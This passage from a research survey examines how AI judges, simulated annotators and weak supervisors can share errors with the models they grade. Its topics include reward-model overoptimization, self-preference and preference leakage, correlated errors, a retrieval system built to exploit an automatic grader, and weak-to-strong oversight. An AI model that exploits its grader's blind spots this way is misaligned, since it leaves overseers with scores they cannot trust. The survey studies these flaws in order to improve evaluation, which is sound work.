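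Ensembles improved results according to both graders, especially when their members came from different pretraining runs. But Eisenstein and colleagues also found errors that all five members shared. In the dialogue task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. After training against the ensemble, about half of the learner's answers were lists. In one task, summaries doubled in length. In another, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers.

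The gold model that Coste and colleagues used might not have penalized the lists. It was trained on AlpacaFarm's human comparisons, in which people tended to choose answers with lists, so it could easily favor lists too. Even if ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization as measured by such a model, people could still find the resulting answers worse.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), one approach gives a single shared network several output layers. This saves memory, but the ensemble members then share all their pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to be the source of much of the error that members have in common.

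A method's advantage in a gold-model test can carry over to a more realistic one. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvPO, which needs only one reward model. It treats a score as less reliable if the answer's internal representation is unlike those in the training data. When a 13-billion-parameter gold model graded the answers, ordinary reinforcement learning overoptimized but AdvPO didn't. The team then trained on human preferences and graded the answers with a combination of GPT-4 and human labellers. AdvPO beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 75% to 18% on summaries and by 31% to 20% on dialogue, and the rest were ties.

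In the same study, training with an ensemble of three reward models probably worked no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. AdvPO beat the ensemble by 77% to 20% on summaries and by 43% to 30.5% on dialogue, almost the same margins as against ordinary reinforcement learning. This comparison is indirect, and Zhang and colleagues used small reward models in the ensemble to keep its total size close to that of their single reward model. Larger ones might have done better.

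### A gold model for creative writing

Researchers still use the gold-model design. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) applied it to judges that give their verdicts in words. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, using the votes on each story as a proxy for preferences. It agreed with the votes on 79% of the pairs it hadn't seen. The team used the gold model's labels to train smaller judges, then used those judges to train story-writing models.

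They compared judges that answer immediately with judges that reason first. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed set of human-written stories. But when the judges were used to train writers, those trained with immediate judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight set-ups. The gold ratings also showed overoptimization, falling between their peak and the end of training by an average of 60 Elo points with immediate judges and 130 with reasoning judges. Elo ratings are computed from wins and losses, as in chess.

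It is unclear whether human readers would agree. The gold model, all the judges and all the writers were Qwen3 models, and the gold model answers immediately, like the judges that won. Raychev and colleagues say that their gold model is not an independent measure of human writing quality. They suggest that when stories drift away from the training data, fine-tuned judges may fall back on the preferences of the original Qwen3 models. The gold model and the immediate judges would then agree because of their common origin.

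The researchers ran one small check with a different judge, a much larger Qwen3 model, on 80 pairs of stories from two of the set-ups. It preferred the writers trained by immediate judges in 42 pairs (52.5%), which the researchers call inconclusive. The gold ratings had shown much larger gaps of 135 and 269 points, which on the usual Elo scale mean winning about 69% and 82% of direct comparisons. With the new judge, those writers won 42.5% and 62.5%. Shared error between the gold model and the immediate judges could explain the drop, but so could the new judge's different grading instructions.

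Another reason for doubt is that, in one set-up, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated writer trained by an immediate judge had the same opening line. Someone who read ten of the stories would notice the repetition, but the judge can't because it sees only two at a time.

### AlpacaFarm's annotators and their added noise

AlpacaFarm, the simulator by Dubois and colleagues, has stronger evidence behind it because its builders repeated the full process with people. Its 13 simulated annotators are OpenAI models prompted in different ways. Five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use the older Davinci003. The prompts differ in their wording, the number of worked examples and how many answer pairs the model judges at once. One GPT-4 annotator has instructions to favor long answers, and another has instructions to favor short ones.

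The program flips a quarter of the training labels by replacing half of them with coin tosses, half of which match the annotator's answer by chance. This also halves the cost, because the replaced labels don't require paid judgements.

The table below shows how often each system's answers beat those of Davinci003. In the simulated column, simulated annotators supplied any preference labels and graded the results, and in the human column people did both.

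| Method | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (training on best-of-n answers) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Imitation of 52,000 example answers | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Imitation of 10,000 example answers | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Imitation of the preferred answer in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

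Only the two imitation methods trained on example answers swap places between the two rankings. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, is 0.94 for these six systems. Adding models that the team hadn't trained raises it to 0.98. These include GPT-4 and the untuned LLaMA model, which are easy to place at the top and bottom.

Only four of the six methods learn from preferences, and those four came out in the same order. Random ordering would produce that match one time in 24. This is decent evidence, but the human test left out two methods because they had done badly during development, so it can't show whether the simulator's poor results for them were accurate.

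Crowdworkers and simulated annotators also favored similar styles. Crowdworkers chose the longer answer 62% of the time and simulated annotators 64%. They chose answers with lists 69% and 63% of the time, respectively. Both can therefore reward padding. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters. Some of the improvement that crowdworkers and simulated annotators agree on may just reflect a preference for longer answers.

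Dubois and colleagues checked directly for overoptimization. With human labels and human grading, win rates rose and then fell as optimization continued. The simulator matched this only if the training labels were noisy:

| Simulated training labels | Did win rates eventually fall? |
| --- | --- |
| 13 annotators, a quarter of labels flipped | Yes, most strongly |
| One GPT-4 prompt, with added flips | Apparently |
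| 13 annotators, no flips | No |
| One GPT-4 prompt, no flips | No |

The single GPT-4 prompt without flips also got a comparison badly wrong, making the best of 1,024 look much better than reinforcement learning when people preferred reinforcement learning. Yet its labels agreed with people's at least as often as the pool's did. As in the first section's calculation, the agreement rate did not predict how the simulator would behave under optimization.

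The team tried flipping 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the simulator's labels and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced overoptimization, so the noise level was not an independent measurement of people. They also measured how often a single label differs from the majority of three others. The rate was 35% for people, 43% for the simulator with flips and 26% for the simulator without them. The rate for people is almost exactly halfway between the other two, so this measurement gives no reason to prefer the version that overoptimizes.

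Gao and colleagues had found overoptimization without any noise, so it doesn't require flipped labels. Both experiments used a poor proxy. Most of the proxies in the gold-model study were much smaller than the gold model. AlpacaFarm's reward model was large, but it learned from only 10,000 pairs. A label with a 25% chance of being flipped carries at most 0.19 bits of information, so the flips cut the information in those pairs by about four-fifths. In both designs, the researcher decides how good the proxy is, which affects when the downturn comes.

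Once Dubois and colleagues had set the noise in their simulated labels, reinforcement learning performed best after 40 to 80 steps, whether it used those labels or human ones. But the best penalty for moving away from the original learner was ten times larger with human labels (0.02 against 0.002). The team attributes this partly to the different scales of the reward scores, and warns that such settings don't transfer.

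The clearest sign of circularity comes from a test in which people graded learners trained on simulated labels. Reinforcement learning had raised the win rate from 37% to 47% as graded by simulated annotators. When people did the grading, the best such learner won 43% of the time, compared with 44% before reinforcement learning. The simulated annotators had also supplied the training labels, so the learner got credit for matching preferences that people didn't share.

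With human labels, reinforcement learning and best-of-1,024 sampling beat the starting learner in human evaluation. Expert iteration gained little, and imitating the preferred answers made the learner worse, but the four methods ranked in the same order as in the simulator. AlpacaFarm was therefore a good guide to which method to use with human labels, but it didn't reliably show whether people would like a learner trained in the simulator. Training on the single GPT-4 prompt without flips produced a learner that people liked better, with a human win rate of 50%, compared with 55% for training on human labels.

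Dubois and colleagues removed one crowdworker from their human data because the worker agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. Random clicking would produce the same rate, so the decision was probably right. But screening people by their agreement with the model that imitates them makes the imitation look better. Checking the worker against other people would have avoided this.

### Whether AI feedback or a better teacher produced the gains

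Many developers now train models on AI feedback with no plan to repeat the process with people. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, asked where the gains from this training came from. Typically, a *teacher* model writes example answers for the learner to imitate, and then a *critic* model compares answers to provide feedback. The teacher was often GPT-3.5, and the critic was often GPT-4, a stronger model.

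One study trained several open models in different ways on the same prompts. AI feedback clearly improved most learners that had imitated GPT-3.5, in some cases by more than ten percentage points. But learners that imitated GPT-4's answers did as well or better without feedback. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, feedback added little or nothing. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4. Much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback had come from introducing a stronger model.

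Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason using a simulated problem with 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers are typically better than 80% of them, while the learner's are typically better than only 40%. Feedback can only reward answers that the learner produces, so it rarely rewards an excellent one. When the learner imitates the teacher, it trains on good answers from the start.

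The critic also graded the finished learners, using the same prompt as in training. This should have favored training on feedback, so the success of plain imitation is more convincing than it would be with a neutral grader. But GPT-4 may also favor answers that imitate its own, and Dubois and colleagues had noticed that their simulated annotators preferred answers from their own model. Human graders would have avoided both problems. Sharma and colleagues chose this design partly to reduce concerns about overoptimization, but it can't reveal overoptimization that results from differences between the critic and people, because the critic is also the grader.

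Their result may not apply to human feedback. As they point out, people find it much easier to choose between two detailed answers than to write one, so human comparisons can teach a learner things that human-written examples don't. A language model, by contrast, can write a good answer about as easily as it can judge one.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) directly compares training on AI feedback with training on human feedback, with people grading the results. Both kinds of training started from the same sort of learner, which had been trained only to imitate examples.

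| Human raters' verdict | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI feedback beats imitation only | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback beats imitation only | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback beats human feedback | 50% | 52% |

On a test of harmlessness, human raters judged 88% of answers harmless after training with AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% after imitation only. Because people did the grading, these gains can't come from a labeller and a grader sharing a language model's preferences. But both kinds of feedback also made answers longer, which may have swayed the raters.

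This result favors AI feedback more than AlpacaFarm's human test did, where the best learner trained on AI labels scored five points below the one trained on human labels. The tasks, models and raters all differed, so the two results don't conflict. The comparison also covers only finished learners. People would have to grade the same learner at several stages of training to show whether AI feedback leads to overoptimization sooner than human feedback does.

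## Language-model judges that are related to the model they score

The most direct way to test for circularity is to keep a model's answers fixed and change only the judge. If a related judge rates the answers higher than an unrelated one does, and people agree with the unrelated judge, the higher rating comes from errors that the related judge shares with the model.

### Students judged by their teachers

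Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied a common arrangement in which one language model writes example answers, a smaller student model learns to imitate them, and a language model then grades the student. Preference leakage is their name for the extra credit that a student gets when its grader is related to the model that wrote the examples. They tested three kinds of relationship:

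- **Same model.** One model writes the examples and grades the student.
- **Inheritance.** One of the two models was built from the other, or learned from its output.
- **Same family.** The two are different versions or sizes, such as two GPT models.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained one copy of Mistral 7B and one copy of Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then acted as judges and compared the trained models' answers in pairs on two standard question sets, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

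Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. The leakage score for two models is

A(i, j) = [W(i, i) + W(i, j)] / 2

score = ½ { [W(i, i) − A(i, j)] / A(i, j) + [W(j, j) − A(j, i)] / A(j, i) }

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o and Gemini each judged their own student the winner. GPT-4o gave its Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of the two, 45.95%. Gemini's figure for its own student, 63.2%, is 16.9% above the two judges' average for that student. The leakage score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, or 18.4%. When win rates are near 50%, the score is close to the difference between the two judges' win rates for the same student, which here is 18.3 points.

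The table shows the average score over both question sets for the GPT and Gemini pair, with Mistral students.

| Relationship between judge and example writer | Leakage score |
| --- | --- |
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance test, a student wrote the examples for a second student, and the original teacher judged the second student. The teacher's preferences were therefore almost unchanged after two rounds of imitation. The judges in the last row were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The score in that row may not differ from zero, because rewording the judges' instructions moved one Arena-Hard score from 28.7% to 38.7% and another from −1.5% to 4.5%. Older judges may also choose less consistently, which would hide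 a preference.

Li and colleagues then replaced some of the teacher's examples with answers from people or other models, keeping between 10% and 70% of the originals. The leakage score rose with the teacher's share, and they found no threshold below which the leakage disappeared.

When the teachers only compared pairs of answers and the student trained on those comparisons, the score was 5.2%, against 23.6% for imitation. Comparisons seem to pass on much less of a judge's preferences than whole answers do. That is reassuring for simulated feedback, but the result comes from one pair of models and one round of training. Harder optimization against the same labels could produce more leakage.

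The judges couldn't reliably recognize their own students' answers, and were right between 30% and 53% of the time when asked to. Yet a small classifier trained to tell which of the three students had written an answer was right 82% of the time. Much of what it detected was probably surface style. When another model rewrote the answers to change their style but not their content, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was also lowest on mathematical questions, where a judge's taste matters less.

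The score only measures how far two judges disagree, so it misses any bias they share. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, it was −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students, even though each model was judging its own student. Perhaps these two models give high ratings to the same kind of answer. If so, both could overrate both students compared with human ratings, and the score would still be zero.

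Only human verdicts can settle that, and Li and colleagues had three annotators compare the students' answers to 100 questions. Relative to the annotators' majority verdicts, Gemini was the most biased toward its own students, GPT-4o was second and Llama was the least biased.

In a second comparison, GPT-4 judged pairs of answers that humans had already labelled. Each pair included an answer from a model trained on GPT output, such as Vicuna. GPT-4's rate of errors in favor of the related model was 17.8 points higher than its rate of errors against it. The paper describes these pairs in two ways. In one description, GPT-4's own answers are compared with the related model's, so the figure may partly measure GPT-4's preference for its own writing. Instructing GPT-4 to be impartial didn't reduce the gap (18.3 points). Estimating the bias from similar labelled examples and subtracting it reduced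 the gap to 7.3 points.

### Mistakes that unrelated models share

A judge can favor a model from another company if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Simple agreement is a poor measure of this, because two accurate models agree most of the time just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for accuracy with a measure they call CAPA:

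CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with given accuracies would agree if their errors were unrelated. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. They would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%.

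Suppose the two models are actually both right on 75 questions and both wrong on 15. If they choose the same wrong option on 12 of the 15, they agree on 87 questions and CAPA is about 0.63. If they do so on only 3, they agree on 78 and CAPA is 0.37. An older measure, error consistency, gives 0.69 in both cases because it does not depend on which wrong option each model chose. The full version of CAPA also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

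Goel and colleagues put 8,707 exam questions to 39 models, once as multiple choice and once with free-text answers. They used the multiple-choice results to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to nine language-model judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Because accurate models might both resemble accurate judges and earn higher marks, the researchers controlled for accuracy, and the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65.

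A judge that favors a related model can reverse a ranking. Qwen 2.5 72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen 2.5 7B, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Goel and colleagues note that they have shown only a correlation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing the model's ability.

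Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, show how models can get credit for wrong answers when they share mistakes. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. The researchers then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others.

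Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right, the model it grades gets 60 right, and the judge accepts only answers that match its own. Both are right on 55 questions, only the model is right on five, and both are wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 15, the judge accepts 55 + 9 = 64 answers, four more than the model got right. If they chose wrong options at random, they would match on about five of the 15. The judge would then accept about 60 answers, the true number, because the wrong answers it accepts would offset the five correct ones it rejects.

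When a model is better than its judge, the judge usually wrongly rejects more answers than it wrongly accepts. Kim and colleagues found this pattern throughout. Judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. Once the learner becomes better than such a judge, the test understates its real improvement. This circularity differs from flattery because the judge's own ability limits what the test can reward.

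Both studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared only those from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same after accounting for company and size. Errors in the answer keys could explain part of this, because two accurate models would both give the true answer and both be marked wrong. Both studies compare weak and strong models released by early 2025, so they don't show that errors have become more alike since then.

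### When a judge prefers its own answers

A judge is most closely related to the model it scores when the two are the same model. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), a 2024 study by Panickssery and others found that models recognize and favor their own text, and that models better at recognizing it favored it more.

The main rival explanation is that a strong model prefers its own answers because they are better. Chat and summarization tasks can't settle whether this is true, because they have no agreed correct answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks, whose answers a program can check. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The researchers focused on pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

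When strong judges preferred their own answers, those answers were usually correct. When Qwen 2.5 72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, the answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because its own answers were rarely wrong. For example, if its answer is correct in 96 of 100 pairs and it chooses all of those, plus 86% of the other four, then the answer is correct in about 97% of the pairs where it chooses its own.

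Overall accuracy, like the agreement rates in the first section, can therefore hide errors that the judge and the learner share. The judge can be very accurate on average and nearly useless on the few questions where it makes the same mistake as the learner.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offer another explanation for self-preference. If a judge answers a question wrongly, the question is probably hard for it, so it may judge badly no matter who wrote the answers. To test this, they replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control.

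On factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B favored its own wrong answers at a rate of 35.5%, 0.3 points above the control. Larger Qwen models were still biased relative to the control. The rate for Qwen 2.5 72B was 62%, 19 points above the control, but it came from only 50 wrong answers. Chen and colleagues had found that self-preference shrinks when judges write out their reasoning first, but with the control, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models sometimes got worse.

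Roytburg and colleagues make a good case that authorship matters less than earlier studies suggested, but this doesn't show that a related judge is safe. Subtracting the two figures for Qwen 2.5 72B shows that it favored other models' wrong answers over right ones at a rate of about 43%. A learner gets false credit whether the judge prefers its own writing or would have made the same mistake. The control also removes some shared error from the measurement, because another model's wrong answer is often the same wrong answer.

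Some apparent favoritism comes from the labels. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) compared judges that matched the model being scored with judges that didn't, using the same answers from tasks where a model works from supplied documents. Judges seemed to approve too many bad answers, but the paper attributes this to a mismatch between the labels and the judges' instructions rather than to leniency toward their own model.

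### Panels of judges from different families

A natural remedy is to let models from several companies vote. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of judges on such a panel affects the result. Models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judged pairs of answers from all four families to 194 prompts. Each pair was shown in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments. Judges graded answers from a related model in their own family, but never their own answers.

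Awuni and colleagues measured bias by comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% support, while the other three judges gave them 54%. By this measure, judges from all four families favored their relatives, by between 3.4 points (Llama) and 8.4 points (Gemma). A simpler measure, whether a judge prefers its own family's answers to everyone else's, gave Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi none, but it mostly reflected quality because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

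Human verdicts were also available for 248 of the comparisons. Adjusting for them left the family effect unchanged, so better answers don't explain it, though this check is rough because the humans often disagreed with one another. Much of the effect seems to come from familiarity. Each word of a relative's answer was about twice as predictable to a judge as a word from another family's answer, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. Other panels produced a different outcome from a family-balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

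Balancing the families removes only the errors that differ between them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. One hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with their majority. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

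k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6.

| Question set | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

The table's comparison unfairly favors the best judge, because identifying that judge requires the human answers. Still, when all nine judges agreed on an MNLI question, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would almost never be wrong. Ten human annotators were equivalent to between four and six independent ones. That estimate may be too high, because it treats the annotators as interchangeable and their answers come from the same pool that defined the correct ones.

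Studies disagree about how much more similar judges' errors are when the judges come from the same model family. In Kohli's panel, errors were only slightly more correlated within a family than across families, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels shopping data, found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. This may be because some of its judges differ mainly in their prompts. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors.

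These figures measure how much judges resemble one another, but circularity depends on how much they resemble the learner. If a panel averages its judges' scores, the covariance between its error and the learner's is the average of the judges' covariances. By the formula in the first section, the panel's false gain is then the average of its judges' false gains, however many judges it has. The judge in that section has a false gain of 0.62. If it joins a panel with three judges whose errors are unrelated to the learner's, the panel's false gain is about 0.16. If all four judges share as much error with the learner as the first one does, the false gain stays at 0.62. Adding judges from other companies helps only if they share less error with the learner.

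### Search engines graded by their own ranking tool

In information retrieval, the study of search systems, the same program can both rank documents and grade the ranking, because both tasks involve estimating how relevant each document is to a query. Traditionally, people do the grading, most prominently at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where many teams submit systems for the same queries.

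The TREC 2024 organizers compared human grades with those of UMBRELA, a tool that asks a language model to grade each passage, and concluded that it could replace people. Their evidence was a Kendall's tau of 0.89 across all 75 systems. Tau is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, pointed out that very bad systems are easy to rank. Without the worst 15, tau was 0.84. Among the top 20 it was 0.51, which means the human and UMBRELA rankings put about a quarter of those pairs in opposite orders.

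Clarke's team had also entered a system designed to exploit automatic grading. It sorted passages by GPT-4o's judgments, using a different prompt from UMBRELA's. The system ranked fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under human graders, so exploiting the automatic grader did not require an exact copy of it.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated every team using UMBRELA to sort its results. They re-sorted all the submissions by UMBRELA's grades and scored the new rankings using both UMBRELA's grades and human grades.

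| Measure | Original systems | After sorting by UMBRELA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tau, top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Tau, top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Tau, top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five re-sorted systems, tau was −0.40, but five systems form only ten pairs, and people had graded just 27 queries. Sorting every system's results by the same grades also makes the systems more alike, which would lower tau even with a fair grader. The scores are stronger evidence. On a scale where 1 is perfect, twelve re-sorted systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human grades.

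Sorting by UMBRELA's grades improved the rankings according to human judges, so a team has good reason to build the tool into its search engine. Doing so makes the tool useless for grading that engine, even if the team isn't trying to cheat.

Less direct relationships have similar effects. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) found that language-model judges clearly favor ranking tools based on language models, but found no bias for or against AI-written text. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) used several ranking tools as graders, and each tended to give the highest scores to itself and its own family. Automatic graders also differ from people on individual documents. In the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), the best of 36 sets of automatic grades matched human grades only 30% to 34% of the time.

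*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) recommends several safeguards. Researchers should not grade a system with a tool that may be part of it, and could reserve one model family for grading. If they use a panel, they should exclude any judge related to the system. Organizers of shared tests should keep the judge and its prompt secret. Most importantly, they should keep collecting human grades, including for recent systems, because a judge that correctly ranked older search engines without language models has not yet been tested on the systems most likely to share its errors.

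Human grades protect against circularity only if people make them independently. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns against showing people the judge's verdict and asking them to correct it, because they tend to accept it even when it is wrong. The judge's errors then enter the human labels and inflate any agreement later measured between the two. Grading without the verdict avoids this but is slow, and people often change their criteria as they go. The article suggests having experts decide which facts a good answer must contain and a language model check whether each answer contains them. The model can still make mistakes when checking, but it no longer decides what counts as a good answer.

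## Weaker models in place of human supervisors

The simulated overseers so far were meant to judge about as well as people do. Other experiments use overseers that are deliberately worse than the system they supervise. These experiments simulate *scalable oversight*, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than they do. If such a system writes a million lines of complicated code, no reviewer can reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted. To study this problem in advance, researchers usually use a small or badly informed language model as the supervisor.

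### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set up the best-known version at OpenAI:

1. They trained a small language model on correct labels for a task. This is the weak supervisor. It then labelled new examples, making mistakes along the way.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do at best. Its score is the ceiling.

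The result is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would score 60% and recover none of the gap. Burns's team hoped the student would outperform the supervisor because a large model may already have learned the task in pretraining, so that the weak labels only need to indicate which task to do.

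| Task | Gap recovered by simply training on weak labels |
| --- | --- |
| 22 language benchmarks | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the two models were closer in size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

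Adding a term to the training loss that rewarded the student for being confident, even when it disagreed with its supervisor, helped a great deal on the language benchmarks. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. No method worked on every task, and results were weakest on the preference task, which is the closest of the three to how developers use human feedback.

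### Errors that the student copies

Here, shared error lowers the student's score instead of raising it, because the student is graded against correct labels and loses points for every error it copies from its supervisor. The result can still overestimate how well a student would do under human supervisors if it would copy their errors more readily than a weak model's.

Suppose a person and a small model each label 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the student they supervise could get all 100 right. If the student copies 15 of the model's 30 errors, it scores 85% and recovers half of the gap between 70% and 100%. If it copies 24 of the person's 30 errors, it scores 76% and recovers a fifth of the gap. This difference can't be predicted from the supervisors' accuracy, which is the same.

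Burns and colleagues name two important differences between their experiment and the real problem of humans supervising stronger models. One is that a large model may find human errors easier to copy than a small model's errors. Large models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they are good at predicting what a person would say, mistakes included. Nothing in their pretraining prepares them to predict what a particular small model would say. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although training pushed all of them to match its labels. If the errors had been human, larger students might have copied more of them than smaller ones did.

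The second difference is that the pretraining data already contains human judgements on many of these tasks. A student that has read thousands of simple science questions online may know the answers before any supervisor labels them, but it would have no human answers to read for a problem that no person can solve. People also wrote the answer keys, so a student could even get credit for repeating a human mistake that appears in the key. This is closer to the circularity described in earlier sections.

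The weak and strong models also came from one family, with the same general architecture and pretraining data. Shared pretraining may give both models the same misconceptions, which the strong model would then keep, and the experiment would understate what a less closely related supervisor could achieve. But the experiment could also overstate how well a strong model would overcome its supervisor's errors when the supervisor is human. Many of a small model's errors come from its size, and a larger model from the same family no longer makes them, while human errors may be of a different kind, such as wishful thinking or a preference for confident prose. The language experiments don't separate these effects because they included no unrelated supervisor of equal accuracy.

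The team ran one test on images that addressed the second difference, using AlexNet, an older image classifier, to supervise models that had learned from images without labels. The students did much better than AlexNet, so the effect doesn't depend on having seen labels in pretraining. The test gives little evidence about whether students would copy human errors.

### Why a supervisor's accuracy is not enough

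*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) shows theoretically that a student's improvement over its weak supervisor is roughly equal to its *misfit*, the amount by which it fails to match the supervisor's labels after training. The result applies to regression, where models predict numbers and researchers measure the squared error.

In a simple case, the supervisor's error has two parts, one that the student can represent and one that it can't. Suppose the total squared error is 5. A student that can represent 4 units of it learns those and ends with an error of 4, while a student that can represent only 1 unit ends with an error of 1. The second student improves on the supervisor by 4 units and the first by only 1, even though the supervisor is the same.

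*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) extends this to several supervisors and proves that choosing or weighting them by their own errors can be arbitrarily worse than the best choice. It also shows that a researcher without correct labels may be unable to notice the problem. In its example, each of two supervisors gives the same labels in two possible worlds that differ only in what the correct labels are. A model trained on the first supervisor's labels has a squared error 1 higher than the supervisor's in one world and 3 lower in the other. Comparing the supervisors with each other doesn't help, because their disagreements show only how their errors differ, not the error they share.

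These proofs assume that the student's output depends linearly on its training labels, which isn't true of a fully fine-tuned language model. But some evidence suggests that the same idea applies to language models. Goel and colleagues, whose similarity measure appeared in the previous section, ran weak-to-strong training with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. Li and Cai cite these results as evidence that the gain depends on how supervisor and student complement each other, not only on accuracy.

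This matters for methods that use agreement as a sign of truth. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a student that learns from several weak models, starting with the examples on which they all agree. The student usually ended up giving the most weight to the best supervisor, without any information about which one that was. But as with the reward-model ensembles, agreement doesn't reveal misconceptions that all the supervisors share, and human supervisors seem likely to share some too.

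*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) asks a weak model the same question several times and gives less weight to unreliable labels. The paper acknowledges that the method may not handle the subjectivity and bias of human labels. A person who holds a mistaken belief will give the same wrong answer every time.

### A nearly closed gap that did not transfer

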